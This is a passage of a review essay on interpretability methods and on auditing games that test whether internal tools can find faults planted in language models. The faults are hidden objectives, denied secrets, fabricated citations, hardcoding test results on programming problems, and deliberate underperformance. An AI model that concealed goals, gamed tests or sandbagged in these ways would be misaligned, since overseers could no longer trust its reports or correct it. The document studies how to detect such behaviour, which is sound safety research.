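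Some researchers do not regard such features as errors. Makelov and colleagues (2024) had described a similar illusion, in which a swap combines a direction that has no effect on later layers with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that an intervention may pass through directions that have no effect on later layers and still reflect how the model works. Sutter and colleagues object because the two directions are causally unrelated in the model, whether or not one of them affects later layers. They admit that "causally unrelated" is hard to define exactly for a neural network.

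A researcher can use a parasite feature to control a model's output even though the feature is a false explanation of that output. Suppose a model has one direction that represents whether it is being tested and another that controls refusals. A linear map might combine them, so that swaps make the model refuse or comply as if it refused only in tests. This would not show that the model's refusals depend on being tested. Evaluating the map on new inputs might not expose the error, because both directions are real and may work on those inputs too.

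### Several explanations of one network

Even without parasites, a network may match more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues call the approach behind distributed alignment search "what-then-where", since it first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. Sutter and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it.

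In an example from Geiger and colleagues, one system for the two-equality task computes two equalities, E₁ and E₂, and compares them. Another computes E₁ and, separately, the final answer D. Since D is true exactly when E₁ and E₂ agree, E₁ and D determine E₂. A reversible map can therefore turn (E₁, D) into (E₁, E₂), which makes the second system look as if it compared the two equalities, even though it computed the answer directly.

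This is the underspecification problem again, applied to explanations instead of trained models. If two explanations agree on the swaps tested, those tests can't show which one will hold on new inputs.

Perfect swap accuracy leaves several questions open. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under matching interventions, but this agreement need not show where the network represents each variable. Locating them also requires assigning each of the algorithm's variables to a separate group of the network's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the map between a given network and a given algorithm isn't unique.

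Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that researchers state exactly what they want to know and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. If changing an activation makes a model refuse, the experiment shows that the change causes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the model's only refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist against a new jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues compare explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same until a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a new kind of intervention can separate explanations that earlier interventions could not.

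Their proposal limits what a researcher may claim, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. Two explanations that differ only in how they label the variables may predict equally well whether a model will refuse. If they predict different behaviour on a new kind of jailbreak, the researcher has to test that jailbreak or find a reason to prefer one explanation.

### Starting from a different assumption

Researchers can replace the assumption that each feature is a single direction with another restriction, rather than allow every possible map. Some restrict the shape of features, and others look at the network's weights or at how the network changes during training.

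**Dictionaries with larger entries.** A standard sparse autoencoder uses many latents to approximate a circle. One could instead give each dictionary entry several directions and charge the penalty once per entry:

ĥ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + …, with the penalty λ(‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + …).

Here each Dᵢ is a small set of directions and zᵢ is a list of their strengths. A single entry with two directions can reproduce every point on a circle exactly. Engels and colleagues found their circles for days and months by grouping similar directions from ordinary autoencoders and examining each group together. Both approaches assume that a feature fits in a small flat subspace, so they wouldn't find the onion representations of the small recurrent networks. Researchers also have to choose the size of the groups, and nobody knows the right size for most concepts.

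Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn a dictionary from the differences between paired inputs, where each pair differs in a few unknown concepts. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, apart from their order and scale. This is a stronger guarantee than ordinary sparse autoencoders have. The assumption that the pairs vary enough is untested. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them, and a developer can't easily check that every important concept has varied independently.

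**Decomposing the weights.** The patterns in activations come partly from the data, but the weights belong to the network alone. In 2025, Apollo Research proposed a method that splits a network's parameters θ into components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

and trains them to meet three requirements. They must add up to the original parameters, only a few should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A component is then a piece of the network's machinery, and the researcher can test it by removing it.

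On the small network that stores five features in a pentagon, the method recovered one component per feature. It doesn't require a feature to have a direction in activation space. But the 2025 demonstrations used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, and the method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. It also assumes that a network's mechanisms add up in its parameters and that each input uses only a few of them. If a large model uses thousands of mechanisms for every token, the decomposition may be correct and still too complicated to understand.

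**Training networks with few connections.** Another option is to train networks that are easier to interpret. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost all the weights were zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss, and in some cases the researchers could trace them connection by connection.

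Using a sparse model avoids the search for an alignment map, since the variables can be individual neurons. But a sparse model needs much more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same performance, and Gao and colleagues had not scaled the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. An explanation of a sparse model applies to an ordinary one only if both solve the task in the same way. Two models that give the same answers may solve it differently, so a developer would have to either deploy the sparse model or find separate evidence about the ordinary one.

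**Measuring structure during training.** A change in how a network computes may also change its loss landscape. Researchers can use the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory to detect such effects without knowing how the network stores its features or assuming that it stores them as directions in activations. Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer transformer with about three million parameters. They used its changes to divide training into stages, which they could link to new abilities, such as predicting a word from the one before it and later copying patterns from earlier in the text.

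The coefficient can show when something changed but not what the network learned, so the researchers needed other methods to interpret each stage. Researchers estimate it by sampling parameters near the trained ones, and they can't check the estimates against an exact value in a large language model. Using the coefficient as a warning sign also assumes that important structural changes alter it noticeably. A small mechanism that affects only rare inputs might barely change the average loss, so the coefficient could miss it for the same reason that ordinary tests do.

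## Whether looking inside a model improves on testing it

An internal method that rests on a doubtful assumption may still find a fault that tests missed. To learn how often this happens, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they train a fault into a model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it. They call such a model a model organism and the search an auditing game.

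### A hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that sparse autoencoders, a tool for looking inside a model, were only one of several techniques in the exercise. The teams' success therefore doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed.

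*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that auditors with sparse autoencoders couldn't find the root cause of this model's behaviour unless they also had the training data. A developer has that data, but an outside auditor may not.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, did lead an automated auditor to the root cause without the training data. It uses a language model to describe an activation in words. The same paper warns that the describing model can add inferences, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description. This does little harm in an auditing game, because the organisers know the root cause and can check the auditor's answer. In a real audit, someone has to check the description by other means, such as steering or searching the training data. The paper argues that such checks are available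 mainly for ordinary behaviour, where people need the tool least.

### Secrets that a model denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared internal methods with clever prompting. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret and deny having it:

- One gives hints about a secret word without saying it.
- One follows an extra instruction that appears in its prompt in encoded form.
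- One answers as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman.

The auditor was a small language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It had to guess the secret from one exchange with the audited model and the output of one technique.

One internal technique was the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to a middle-layer activation and lists the highest-scoring words. On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders both helped the auditor in most settings. The same readings from the original model, before it learned the secret, generally did not help, so the useful signal came from the secret, not the extra text.

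When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best techniques needed no access to activations. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. It revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender over 90% of the time, as did a similar technique in which the model writes the user's next message. Internal techniques helped less with these two secrets, and almost no technique revealed the secret word.

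Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results of internal methods by noting that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case the secret is often missing from the activations the auditor reads. Internal methods therefore also depend on choosing an input that makes the model use the information.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. In each pair, they trained one model more strongly not to admit the behaviour.

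The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and it ended by listing ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool:

| Additional tool | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, writing the user's turn, or continuing raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
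| The same three, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The second and third rows involve the same kinds of access. The gain came from a helper that tried many more prompts than the agent did alone, so an audit can improve a lot without looking inside the model.

Internal tools helped on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions. Five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made little difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. On models with stronger training against admissions, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

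These averages hide some large effects. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw latents about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, but in 15 with each of two prompting tools. Another behaviour was giving only praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No internal tool revealed it, but a helper that made the model write users' messages did so in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

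An agent can also fail to use the right clue from a tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering did worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have. A more capable agent might get more from the same tools, so these success rates measure the tool and the agent together.

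### Holding the prompting constant

If an auditor with an internal tool also prompts the model better than an auditor without one, a comparison may credit the tool with gains that came from the prompting. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to prevent this. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, for example whether to buy a car, from ten facts such as its price and colour. Each model followed a random rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models had learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none.

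Every auditor saw the same ten decisions and had to predict the model's other decisions. Let D be those ten decisions, V any explanation, W the output of an internal tool, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that for an ideal auditor,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If it reveals nothing more, the gain is zero. A gain of five percentage points requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. A real auditor can gain even when I is zero, because a tool may spell out something that the auditor could have worked out from the decisions but didn't.

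The results, in percentages of decisions predicted correctly, were:

| Auditor's extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| None, but a program searches all possible rules | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

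Relevance patching is one of a family of gradient-based methods, which estimate how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would change if each part of the input changed slightly. These were the only internal methods that helped consistently. They approximate the model's computation near one input and don't require each concept to have its own direction.

The last row makes their advantage look smaller. When the explanations were false, a simple program that searched for rules consistent with the ten decisions did almost as well as relevance patching, without access to the model's internals. But the program was given the form of the rule. Relevance patching was also clearly better at identifying which facts the rule used. On a measure that accounts for both missed facts and facts wrongly included, it scored 78.4% for models without explanations, compared with 68.0% for the program and 61.6%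 for the auditor with only the decisions.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at why the other methods failed. The logit lens, for instance, mostly reflected which fact the model was reading about, whatever that fact's role in the rule. A model can clearly represent a fact, such as the colour of a car, without using it to decide. Scores from sparse autoencoders were no better than chance at separating the facts that mattered from those that didn't, while gradient methods had an AUC above 0.79.

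### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour from ordinary models instead of planting it, and tested its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B read code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers the function returned in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30, which showed that the original names had caused the error.

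They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if its frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by at most 15. Opus could also use activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

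None of the three tools improved the predictor's performance. The result was the same for two target models and with predictors from two other developers, and a night of automated attempts to improve the prompts and settings didn't change it. Karvonen had led the work that introduced activation oracles, so bias against such tools is unlikely to explain the result.

The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly included the causal link for 0.6%. In the randomNum case, a description that mentions parameter names and number ranges adds little for someone who can already see both in the transcript.

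This test is more natural than an auditing game, but it leaves out what may be the hard part of an audit, noticing that something is wrong. Opus already knew what the odd behaviour was and only had to predict what would change it. Karvonen and colleagues also let tools read activations but not change them, because an auditor who could change them might come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The study is therefore not evidence against steering or other interventions.

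### How realistic the planted faults are

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one because training on a narrow set of examples leaves traces throughout the model. In an earlier version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models without any unrelated conversations, and internal methods worked unrealistically well. The advantage largely disappeared after they mixed in ten times as much unrelated text.

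Szablewski and colleagues tested the effect of training more systematically. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the main comparison, activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time. The rate fell to 16.3% when a new model learned the quirk by imitating the outputs of one of these models. It was 10.8% when the researchers added the quirk during a stage of the model's original training, which is probably closer to how a natural fault arises.

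The strongest results also required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which a developer may not have if the fault appeared gradually during training. All these models had only about one billion parameters, and a liking for Italian food may leave different traces from a plan to deceive. The results show that an audit's success depends heavily on how the fault got into the model, but they don't measure the success rate for natural faults.

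Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training in *Pando* had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most at revealing a model's rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Some of the failures in *Pando* may therefore come from damage to the models, though the evidence is only a correlation.

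Uncertainty about realism affects how much an internal check is worth. Suppose that 1% of models have a hidden fault, and that a check raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If the check detects 40% of faults, an alarm raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 7.5%. If it detects only 15% of natural faults, an alarm still raises the probability to 2.9%, which might justify a closer look. A negative result lowers the probability only to 0.6% in the first case and 0.9% in the second. An unreliable check can therefore be worth running for its alarms, even if a negative result gives almost no reassurance.

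### When an interpretation counts as an evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an account of a model's internals can itself evaluate the model if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some experiment could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds up when researchers repeat the analysis or change the inputs, and predictive if it identifies failures before anyone has seen them.

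One example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", using the masculine form. Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and a researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which wouldn't. Sentences like those in the training data can't show which, so the researcher has to test the neuron on sentences about men who aren't doctors and doctors who aren't men.

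Here the researcher used the internal finding to choose which tests to run, but still had to run them. The agent that discovered the model's scepticism about AI regulation worked in the same way, using the latents to find a possible topic and the model's answers to confirm the behaviour. Current methods can sometimes guide testing like this, which is a more modest role than certifying a model as safe. Lee, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many existing interpretations fall short of their standards, because an intervention often affects several behaviours at once or works on one input and fails on a similar one.

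Others care more about whether an interpretation helps than whether it is correct. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at safety interventions and measures progress on proxy tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism. By the pragmatic standard, a tool has to beat the best alternative at the same job. In these auditing studies, interpretability tools mostly haven't done so, except for gradient methods in *Pando* and some tools on a few individual behaviours.

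The problem with this standard is that the result depends on the task chosen. If prompting can expose most planted faults, a tool that finds the rest gets little credit. Some faults do resist prompting. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. On their own hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against admitting their faults, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Internal evidence would be most valuable in these cases, but so far it has made little difference.

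Fully understanding a neural network's mechanisms may be impossible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, which they call the principle of explanatory optimism. If the conjecture is false, they conclude, full mechanistic understanding is intractable. They accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

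Internal evidence could still be useful even if the conjecture is false. In *Pando*, relevance patching helped auditors identify the facts behind a decision, although it didn't fully show how the network had combined them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations at each layer over some distribution of data. A faithful explanation can therefore miss what the model does on rare inputs, just as a test or a probe can.
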